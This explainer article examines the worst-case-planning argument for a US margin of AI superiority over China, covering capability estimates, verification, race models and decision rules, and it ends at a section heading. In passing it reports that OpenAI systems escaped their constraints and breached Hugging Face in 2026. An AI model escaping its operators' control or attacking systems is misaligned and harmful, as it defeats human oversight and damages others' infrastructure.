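# Worst-case planning and safety margins as a case for AI superiority

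## The argument for a margin of superiority

Worst-case planning means choosing a policy based on the most dangerous thing an opponent might be able to do, rather than what it will most likely do. Applied to artificial intelligence, it supports the claim that if a state cannot tell how far a rival's AI has come, it needs to be well ahead by its own best estimate to be sure it is not behind. The main case is the rivalry between the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems.

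*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the leading U.S. models around six months ahead of China's. Suppose that analysts in Washington give the president this estimate with a margin of error of nine months in either direction (the nine is invented for illustration). The United States could then be anywhere from fifteen months ahead to three months behind. The president could accept six months as the best available estimate, pay for better intelligence, or seek an agreement with Beijing that lets each side check what the other is doing. The government could also try to extend the estimated lead to nine months or more, so that even the largest error would leave the country no worse than level.

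A *lead* is how far one side's AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. If a Chinese company releases a model in October that is about as good as one an American company had in April, the American lead is six months. The comparison is between *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Analysts also measure leads in computing power or test scores, and these measures can give very different results. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, puts US systems "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones, but also cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. *Parity* means that neither side has a lead that matters. A *margin of superiority* is a lead that a state seeks beyond parity, so that misjudging its rival does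 not leave it behind.

*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The *safety-speed trade-off* is the assumption that taking care over a system's safety slows its developer down.

### The five premises

None of the officials and companies quoted below sets the argument out in full, so the following version is a reconstruction.

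1. A state cannot know its rival's progress in AI well.
2. Falling behind could be catastrophic and hard to reverse.
3. Under such uncertainty, a state should plan for the worst plausible case, meaning the most dangerous case that its planners still count as credible.
4. A margin of superiority covers that case.
5. The margin costs less than the risk it removes.

Conclusion: the state should seek a margin of superiority.

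Premise 1 both motivates the argument and sets the size of the margin. If *L* is the estimated lead and *E* is the largest plausible error in the rival's favor, the true lead could be as small as *L* − *E*. The state can therefore be sure it is not behind only if *L* is at least as large as *E*. In the example, *L* is six months and *E* is nine, so the lead is three months too short. If the state's analysts could cut *E* to five months, the existing lead would be enough and the argument would no longer justify a larger one. But if the state knows too little to put any limit on *E*, it cannot say what margin would protect it, and premise 4 fails. The next section, on what rivals know of each other's AI progress, covers how large these errors are.

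Premise 2 contains two claims that need separate evidence. To support the claim of catastrophe, Anthropic argues that a government can deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. To support the claim of irreversibility, Anthropic argues that a lead grows because better models speed up research on chips, biotechnology and AI, and so help to build their own successors.

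There are reasons for doubt on both counts. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, sees no evidence that any military is using an advanced generative model that would give it a decisive new capability, and he regards the decisive advantage that some people expect from superintelligence as theoretical. Triolo also advises companies on China, so he has clients with a stake in the matter. Anthropic itself warns against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. That warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a state that falls behind stays behind. By most Western estimates, China is behind now, and no catastrophe has followed for it. So premise 2 has to rest on what future systems will be able to do, or on a belief that Beijing would use a lead differently from Washington. The section on past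 arms races returns to premise 2, as does the section on planning for the worst case, since the size of the possible loss affects how much caution is reasonable.

Premise 3 is a claim about rational choice. Its most extreme form is maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The section on planning for the worst case covers whether a rule this strict is defensible.

Premise 4 is easiest to defend if the rival does not speed up in response. But Chinese planners can reason in the same way about American AI, which they cannot inspect either, and the two states cannot both be nine months ahead of each other. If China responds to the American margin by speeding up, the United States will lose the extra months it worked to gain. The section on what happens when both sides plan for the worst covers this problem in theory, and the section on past arms races covers what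 rival states did.

Premise 5 is a comparison, so it needs numbers on both sides, and the drawbacks of a margin include more than the money spent on it. If the safety-speed trade-off is real, a state hurrying to gain three months may skip tests. It then gains protection against its rival but runs a higher risk of losing control of its own systems. The section on a lead as time to make AI safe discusses this trade-off. The section after it covers how large a margin can get before its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and the last section covers how much of the conclusion still holds.

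### Two kinds of safety margin

People use "safety margin" for two kinds of lead. A state may hold a lead in case it has misjudged its rival, as described so far, and a developer may hold one to have time to make its own systems safe. A company that is a year ahead, for example, can spend three months testing a model before release and still be in front. Anthropic argues for this second kind of lead when it warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for such a lead earlier, in 2024.

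The same months of lead cannot both protect against error and give developers time for safety work, because a lead protects against error only while the state keeps it, and developers use it up by going slower than they could. Suppose a country has an estimated lead of nine months and a possible error of nine months. If its developers use three of those months for safety work, the estimated lead drops to six and no longer covers the possible error. A government that wants both kinds of protection needs a lead of twelve months. People who argue for a lead often count the same months twice, once as insurance against China and once as time for careful testing.

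Both kinds of margin differ from a wish to dominate. A government may want to be far ahead because it expects larger markets, more influence over international rules or a stronger hand in negotiations. Those may be good reasons, but they are not precautions against misjudging a rival. If Washington learned exactly how capable China's best systems are, it could let a lead that it held only against error shrink to almost nothing. If engineers found a quick and reliable way to make AI systems safe, a lead that existed only to allow time for that work would no longer be needed. Neither discovery would do much to weaken a wish for dominance.

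### How officials and companies have stated the margin

For years before the autumn of 2022, the United States aimed to keep a technological advantage without seeking the largest one possible. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the government blocked exports of chips and other technology when the items had a likely military use, or when the sale would impair America's ability to keep an advantage in advanced commercial technologies with possible military applications.

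The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the subject, said in its 2021 final report that the United States should stay "at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" in microelectronics. A generation is one step in chipmaking technology. The target sets a minimum lead but no maximum, and a two-generation buffer could in principle absorb a misjudgment of one. In remarks that the consultancy WestExec reproduces, the commission's co-chair Bob Work said that America was "110 miles away" from falling to perhaps two generations behind, referring to the distance between mainland China and Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced hardware. Work feared an event that everyone would see happen, rather than a hidden Chinese advance, and two extra generations of chip design would give little protection against the loss of the factories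 that make the chips.

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, delivered at a technology summit on September 16, 2022, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said this was no longer enough, and that for certain technologies "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* described the passage as the administration's most explicit statement so far of its shift on export and investment controls. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, called the speech "a transformational document". Sweeping limits on chip sales to China followed within a month.

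Sullivan's reason was "the foundational nature of certain technologies", such as advanced logic and memory chips, which he described as force multipliers for everything else. He added that America faced a competitor willing to spend almost without limit to overtake it. This reasoning sets no limit on the size of the lead. If chips multiply a country's strength in every other field, any increase in the lead has some value, however well Washington knows where Beijing stands. Had he argued instead from uncertainty about China's position, he would have arrived at a lead of a definite size, which better intelligence could reduce.

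The fullest assessment of the policy is *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?* by Klumpp and Hensing (2024), two researchers at a think tank in Berlin. They conclude that the measures widened the American lead, at least for a time, but at a very high cost. They cite an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the controls took $130 billion off the market value of the American companies affected. They attribute the cost mainly to the policy's goal rather than to clumsy administration, because a government that wants the maximum lead in general-purpose technologies cannot restrict them narrowly. However, they also report that companies hit by the 2022 controls had since raised their research spending by 68%, against 27% for other firms in the comparison, so the lost revenue had not obviously slowed innovation.

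They conclude that a version of the strategy is "fundamentally justifiable" for the United States. They accept Sullivan's view of the technologies and of Beijing's intentions, and they doubt the main alternative of keeping China dependent on American technology and threatening to cut it off in a crisis. China had set out to end that dependence well before 2022, and they think such a threat would be unlikely to stop an attack on Taiwan. Denying China the technology in advance seems to them more reliable. This is a serious defense of a large lead, but it does not depend on uncertainty in American estimates of Chinese AI.

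Klumpp and Hensing also discuss harsher critics. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argues that if America cuts China off unconditionally, China has less to lose in a crisis and America gives up leverage it might need. Jessica Chen Weiss, a scholar of Chinese politics, warns that Washington could make war more likely by overplaying the competition. Both objections bear on premise 5, because they imply that a greater chance of conflict is one drawback of the margin.

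Triolo objects that the government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls, so their defenders cannot say what security the country got for its money. He would return to a sliding scale, with thresholds that move as the technology does. He also points out that the controls forced American companies to withdraw staff from Chinese chip plants, and those companies now see much less of China's chip industry. In the terms used above, a policy meant to increase *L* has probably increased *E* as well. A state that seeks a lead because it cannot see what its rival is doing should worry about this effect, though its size is unclear.

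The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 kept leadership as the goal and gave weight to foreign markets. Anthropic singles out its focus on "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, data centers, models and applications that make up an AI industry. The reasoning is that a country gains influence when the world runs on its technology. This argument for wide adoption does not depend on errors in estimating Chinese capabilities.

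Anthropic has described the margin as both open-ended and finite. Its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that America and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and in the many fields that AI could transform. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, named no upper limit and described the prime question for policy as how to keep China behind "for as long as possible". Five months later, Anthropic argued in its paper on 2028 that Washington might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models through their outputs. In the paper's favorable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so the figure is not a firm limit.

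The paper gives many reasons for wanting those months. Democracies would have time to set rules for the technology before China had equivalent systems in 2029 or 2030, the People's Liberation Army would lack the best tools for cyberattack, and Beijing would have more reason to negotiate on safety. Anthropic concedes that estimates of the present lead are "necessarily uncertain", but it does not derive the 12 to 24 months from that uncertainty. If the margin were meant to absorb error, one would expect the paper to discuss how wrong the estimates could be, and it does not. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that it wants Washington to restrict, which does not refute its arguments but is a reason to ask how it arrived at 12 to 24 months.

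Among current officials, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, came closest to an argument from uncertainty in October 2026, when President Trump named him to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The force will consult groups including consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes the president's first stated aim for it, which is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World". Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports an interview in which Clayton gave a reason, saying that not being first "increases the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries".

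Clayton's word "unidentified" puts his position close to premise 1. If nobody has yet named some of the dangers, a state might well want room for surprises. But he spoke of being first, which a one-day lead would satisfy, and he did not say how large a lead would be enough. Not all unidentified risks come from adversaries, either. His appointment followed a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, beginning with a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The leading developer will often be the first to face such dangers. According to Cybernews, Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

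American practice in the autumn of 2026 was looser than talk of leadership suggests. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in late November that the government still restricted China's access to high-end chips but allowed some sales under license, including Nvidia's H200 processors. Chhabra had urged the administration to refuse exports of that class of chip. A government seeking the largest possible lead would allow no such sales, so the licenses look more like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

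Washington was also holding limited talks with Beijing. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) connects to his repeated warning that international rules could hold America back in its race with China. Yet *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the subject by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and open a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents. If such exchanges work, they reduce the error that a margin has to cover, without requiring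 either country to develop AI faster. They have produced little so far. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

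## What rivals know of each other's AI progress

Premise 1 holds that a state cannot know its rival's AI progress well, and the state might fail to know four things. It may misjudge the rival's present capability, meaning how good the rival's best system is today, whether released or not. It may misjudge the rate of progress, so that an estimate that was accurate in January is badly wrong by December. It may fail to foresee a sudden breakthrough that no trend would have predicted. And it may misread the rival's intentions, even if it knows all about the rival's systems.

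Good evidence about one of these can be useless for judging another. An American analyst who tests a new Chinese model learns a good deal about present capability and almost nothing about what Beijing would do with a better one. A longer lead also does not protect equally well against all four errors. Three extra months would make up for a three-month mistake about present capability, but they may do little against a breakthrough equal to a year of progress, and they could make the rival's intentions worse.

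### What outsiders can see

Released models are the best evidence of a rival's progress, and Washington can study them more easily than Beijing can. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out, so an American laboratory can run and test them for as long as it likes. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so Chinese analysts can query them but cannot examine their internals.

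Published research reveals less about rivals' AI progress than it used to. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that published a set of AI policy proposals in 2026, notes that OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020. Google published the relationship between computing power, data and performance in 2022. Companies have disclosed little of the kind since. Even so, IFP thinks most or all of the leading companies in both countries probably understand the general technical facts, which limits how much either side's methods can puzzle the other.

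Outsiders know least about models that companies use internally but have not released. The OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were such models, and the public learned what they could do because of that accident. According to IFP, neither California's AI safety law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the accident. If American officials depend on voluntary disclosure to learn what American models can do, Chinese planners presumably know even less, and neither government can assume that the other country's companies have released their best models.

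Computing power is easier to observe because data centers are large and use a lot of electricity. Satellites can photograph the buildings, infrared sensors can pick up the heat, and analysts can trace chip sales. But Chinese companies smuggle chips and rent computing power in other Asian countries, so a count of the hardware inside China misses part of what they use. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the technology writer Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, puts the ratio at about sixteen.

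Estimates of spending vary in the same way. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports on a study by a team linked to a Chinese think tank. If only the capital spending of large technology companies is counted, China will invest about one-eighth as much as the United States in 2026. The team preferred a broader count that includes other companies' investment and the cost of training and running models. By that count, China will spend $220 billion, about a quarter of America's $840 billion. The change in definition alone roughly halves the ratio of American to Chinese spending.

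Secret state projects are the hardest to rule out. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons program in closed cities left off most maps. A government could hide a research team in much the same way, though it would have more trouble hiding the power supply of a data center big enough to train a frontier model.

### How far behind China is

Most published estimates of the gap are in months, and they agree fairly well. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, collects several. In September Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that others can run them. Many of these models are Chinese, but Mozilla was comparing open with closed models, so its figure is only indirect evidence of how far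 China trails the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a gap of six to seven months between a Chinese model, GLM 5.3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its chip controls and American companies get better at stopping rivals from copying their models.

Other estimates fall in the same range. 80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Wang puts the gap at six to nine months. IFP uses a historical average of around eight months for Chinese and open-weight models together, from which it predicts that Chinese organizations should be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026.

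Test scores give a much less consistent picture. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, reported on October 9 that the best Chinese models were within about 3 percent of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. Seven weeks later Tom's Hardware reported that on the Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines many tests, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, which is 28 percent lower. New American models had come out in the meantime and the index's method had changed, but a percentage gap also depends heavily on the difficulty of the test, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will have similar scores even if one is far more capable. An official could have cited a recent figure to argue either that China had nearly caught up or that it had fallen well behind.

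The estimates given in months range from three to nine, and most are around six or seven. If that range captured all the uncertainty, the error would be three or four months, which the present American lead would already cover. The nine-month error in the opening example would be much too large.

However, the estimates are not independent. Nearly all of them compare released models, so they would all be wrong in the same direction if one country's companies held their models back longer than the other's. Suppose that American companies release a model four months after finishing it and Chinese companies after one month. A six-month gap between released models would then mean a nine-month gap between the best models that exist. With the delays reversed, the true gap would be three months. The agreement among these estimates is therefore good evidence about released models but weaker evidence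 about unreleased ones.

### Progress, surprise and intent

The rate of Chinese progress is harder to judge because it depends partly on what American companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not closely follow American companies. Chinese developers can adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, learn from stolen secrets or conversations between researchers, and train models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation.

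Similarly, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. If this is right, a forecast that extends the recent Chinese trend will be too high whenever American companies become more secretive. It is also less likely that China will catch up and then pull ahead at the same pace, an alarming scenario, because a developer that depends on following others cannot keep up that pace once it has drawn level.

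Longer forecasts are even less reliable. Wang used to think China was better placed to win in the long run, but he changed his mind over the past year. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, which would matter a great deal if Chinese companies had enough chips. But Wang now sees the gap in computing power widening, and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones. Both views were reasonable readings of the evidence, which suggests that planners should not put much weight on any single forecast of where China will be in 2030.

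The usual example of a surprise is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, and its model rivaled the best American ones. The company claimed to have trained it for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

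Nearly two years after R1, the best Chinese models are still about six months behind, so it did not begin a steady climb to parity. Its more lasting lesson is that an analyst who estimates Chinese capability by counting chips will put it much too low, if the United States really has sixteen times as much computing power and leads by only half a year. R1 came to light because DeepSeek released it, so testers could start measuring it at once and exaggerated claims could be corrected quickly. If a company or government kept a similar advance secret, its rivals' mistaken estimates would remain in place.

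Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. In Washington, she repeatedly heard that America should get further ahead before it considers slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far would be enough. She thinks the problem is more psychological than technical, because people treat Chinese ambitions as achievements and isolated examples as representative.

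Her diagnosis seems right about much of the public debate, but it does not refute premise 1. Some of the people she describes ask whether China might have a secret advantage that benchmarks miss, and a year of benchmark results cannot rule that out. But because they set no limit on the possible error, their worry cannot justify a margin of any particular size.

Neither benchmarks nor satellite photographs show a rival's intentions. Chinese policy has heavily emphasized using AI in manufacturing, according to Wang, and some Chinese researchers expect more from robotics than from ever larger models. An American could take this as a sign that Beijing has a different goal from Washington, or that it is pursuing the same goal by another route. Beijing has similar trouble judging Washington's intentions. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as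 the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese officials have no way to test whether the lead is for defense.

### Reducing the uncertainty

A state that is unsure about its rival's AI progress can try to find out more before it seeks a larger lead. It can gather intelligence on its own or agree with the rival on *verification*, meaning ways for one party to check that another is doing what it has declared or agreed.

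Verification drew wider attention in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research needed to build better ones. They argued that companies were close to fully automating this research, that doing so would carry serious risks, and that governments should therefore have the option of controlling its speed. The signatories have inside knowledge of the work, but IFP observes that the letter gives no specific evidence for any of these claims.

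IFP's own report responds to the letter with 23 recommendations, several of which would reduce uncertainty about China without requiring its consent. The report recommends that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI jointly set up an organization to collect intelligence on Chinese laboratories, regulators and chip companies, and to warn senior officials when Chinese development poses an imminent risk. It also calls for American agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it, much as the agencies already track nuclear material.

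For agreed checks, IFP concentrates on computing power, since every developer of frontier models needs a lot of it and chips are physical objects. It describes four methods:

- Meters attached to a data center could record signals such as power draw, from which inspectors could infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure mechanisms built into the chips could confirm specific claims about how the owner uses them.
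- Inspectors could have a small sample of the computations run again automatically, to see whether the results match what the owner declared.
- An AI system that both sides trust could examine confidential records, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory.

None of these is ready for use. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centers down. Any country that wanted to cheat would have good reason to tamper with the equipment, so IFP proposes a competition with prizes for teams that break a mock agreement undetected or catch others breaking it.

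Even mature verification technology would leave gaps. Inspectors can't use a meter to monitor a data center that nobody has declared, which is why IFP considers intelligence work a necessary complement to verification. Checks on computing power would help most with judging the rate of progress, because they could show whether a country was training much larger models than it had promised. They would help less with detecting breakthroughs, because a team that found a way to get far more out of the same chips, as DeepSeek did on a modest scale, could move ahead while staying within a limit on computing power. Governments would still have to judge each other's intentions, although a government that let inspectors in would give some evidence of its own.

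The cost of trying looks small. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster of chips for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. If it stays under $80 million, that is less than 0.01% of projected American spending on AI this year. A working international system would cost much more, and it might never work well enough for Washington or Beijing to rely on it. Still, if a government spends heavily to widen its lead because it cannot see what China is doing, it is inconsistent to spend almost nothing on ways to find out.

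IFP wants the United States to have both better information and a longer lead. The same report recommends tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, partly because a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. The two aims can conflict. An agreement that held both countries to the same limits would require the United States to give up the chance of pulling further ahead, and Chinese negotiators have less reason to accept inspections from a government that is trying to cut off China's supply of chips.

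### The dialogue with China

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' September statements about their AI dialogue. The texts are nearly identical except in what they call the technology, and both governments promise a channel for communicating about incidents.

The incident channel would need a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National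 Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up.

Each side would learn about accidents through a channel of this kind, but would not routinely learn how capable the other's systems were. A serious incident can still reveal a lot about their capabilities, as the attack on Hugging Face did, so a government might hesitate to report one.

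By the end of November, the dialogue had produced no way to verify anything. The Shenzhen summit seems to have served as the promised November exchange, and news reports from it mention no separate session. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two sides had an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), two Chinese ministries objected to the rules, while Xi called for the two countries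 to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

So far better information has looked like an obvious good. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) gave a reason for doubt in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model in which competitors race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. The version below has two countries and follows Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, who later generalized the model. It has these variables:

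- *x* is a country's capability. It can be anything from 0 to a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the country's effort on safety, from 0 to 1. If the country wins the race, *s* is the chance that its technology works safely, and 1 − *s* is the chance of a disaster that hits both countries.
- *k* = *x* − *s* is the country's performance in the race. Effort on safety slows it down.
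- *η* is enmity, meaning how much a country minds losing. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − *η*, and a disaster is worth 0.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the country with the higher performance always wins. Each country chooses its level of safety under one of three conditions. With no information, it does not even know its own capability. With private information, it knows its own capability but not its rival's. With public information, it knows both.

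Suppose *μ* is 3 and *η* is 0.5, so a safe victory by the rival is worth half as much as one's own. Take two strong countries with capabilities of 2 and 1.9. With private information, each chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *η*), up to a limit of 1. Both capabilities are well above 1 + *η*, which is 1.5, so the countries choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Each can be careful because it knows that it is strong and that its rival is probably weaker.

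If each learns the other's capability, the leader's best choice becomes its lead divided by *η*, again up to a limit of 1. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent. It cannot be more careful, because the laggard would then cut its own safety enough to win. At 0.2 the laggard has nothing to gain from doing so, because letting the leader win is worth half of 0.2, or 0.1, and winning would require the laggard to cut its own safety to just under 0.1.

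Information has the opposite effect on two weak countries whose capabilities are far apart, say 0.6 and 0.1. With private information, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.4 because it fears it may be behind, and the risk is 60 percent. Once it learns that it leads by 0.5, it can choose complete safety and still win.

Under these settings, the average risk across all possible pairs of countries is about 8 percent with private information and 16 percent with public information. With no information at all, both countries choose complete safety and the risk is zero. This counts against recommending better intelligence, because when enmity is high enough and capabilities vary widely enough, countries can be more dangerous if they know each other's capabilities than if they have to guess.

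Emery-Xu and colleagues object to the assumption that the better performer always wins, because research involves luck and a team that is behind may make the discovery first. They add a variable *m* for decisiveness, meaning how strongly a performance lead affects the chance of winning. The chance that country 1 wins is *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)). With a performance lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

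When *m* is low, skipping safety work adds very little to a country's chance of winning, so countries that know they are neck and neck have less reason to skip it. As *m* falls, the risk drops faster with public information than with private information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. The no-information case is never more dangerous than the private one.

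They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much an extra month of work would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists went on publishing important results. By 1942, American scientists could forecast the remaining time accurately, and their government was spending heavily. AI is hard to place on this scale. Companies that believe more computing power reliably produces better models will think *m* is high. But if laggards can copy a leader's methods within months, a small lead may matter very little. There may also be no single finish line, in which case neither model fits well.

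Much also depends on how the gap compares with the time that safety work takes. In the simpler model, a leader can choose complete safety once its lead is at least *η* times the lead it would give up by doing so. Even if losing were as bad as a disaster (*η* = 1), a known lead of six months would be enough for safety work that took six months. So reliable news that the gap between the United States and China is six months or more could be calming, while news that it is only a few weeks could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the launch of Sputnik as an example of dangerous news, because it showed the United States that a rival it had underestimated was close, and the government sped up a satellite program it had not treated as urgent.

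False alarms are also dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Stafford and others (2021), who found that a country that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and so creates more risk than it would with accurate information. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the American response to an imagined Soviet missile lead as an example. Worst-case planning is a deliberate overestimate, so this finding counts against it. Stafford and others also found that a wider gap can raise the risk when enmity is high, which complicates the idea that a wide gap is calming.

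These models deal with information about capability, and neither lets countries inspect each other's safety work or make an agreement about it. Verification could supply information about that work. If a Chinese inspector confirmed that an American company was running the safety tests it had promised, the inspector would learn little about which country was ahead. Some methods IFP describes would suit this purpose, because they are meant to show whether a party has kept an agreement while revealing as little else as possible.

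## Planning for the worst case

However much a government learns about its rival, it must still act on an estimate that could be wrong. According to premise 3, it should then plan for the worst plausible case. But there are other rules for choosing under uncertainty, and a president who applied a different one to the same facts could adopt a different policy.

### Three rules, one decision

Suppose again that the estimated American lead over China is six months. The president has three options. *Holding* keeps the lead at six months and adds no cost. *Widening* extends it to nine months at a cost of 10 units. A *crash program* extends it to eighteen months at a cost of 40. These numbers, and the ones that follow, are illustrative.

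The president's analysts see a 94 percent chance that the estimate is right, a 5 percent chance that it is nine months too high, and a 1 percent chance that it is eighteen months too high because China has a secret project. Being three months behind would do 100 units of harm, nine months 250, and a year 300. Being level or ahead would do no harm. The table adds this harm to the cost of each option.

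| Option | Estimate is right (94%) | Nine months too high (5%) | Eighteen months too high (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 0 | 100 | 300 | 8 |
| Widening | 10 | 10 | 260 | 12.5 |
| Crash program | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Under *maximin*, the president compares only the worst outcome of each option. These are losses of 300, 260 and 40, so the president orders the crash program. The choice would be the same if the chance of a secret project were one in a million.

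To plan for the *worst plausible case*, the president sets aside any case that is not credible, then prepares for the most dangerous one left. If a secret project is not credible, the worst remaining case is a nine-month error, and widening is the cheapest way to cover it. If a secret project is credible, the president has to order the crash program after all. So the policy depends on which cases planners consider credible. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, used the phrase to describe his own planning, which the section on past arms races covers.

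The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American think tank, complained that US defense planners fixated on uncertainty in all their major plans of the 1990s. In its view, they had come to care less about assessing actual adversaries and trends than about imagining the worst.

To *minimize expected loss*, the president multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results. Holding has the lowest expected loss of the three, at 8 (5 percent of 100 plus 1 percent of 300). But this result depends heavily on how bad it is to be behind. If that harm were twice as great, the expected losses would be 16 for holding, 15 for widening and 40 for the crash program, so the president would widen the lead. If it were more than twelve times as great, the crash program would have the lowest expected loss. Someone can therefore reject maximin and still favor a large margin if they can defend a high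 estimate of the harm in premise 2 and a realistic estimate of its probability.

### When maximin is reasonable

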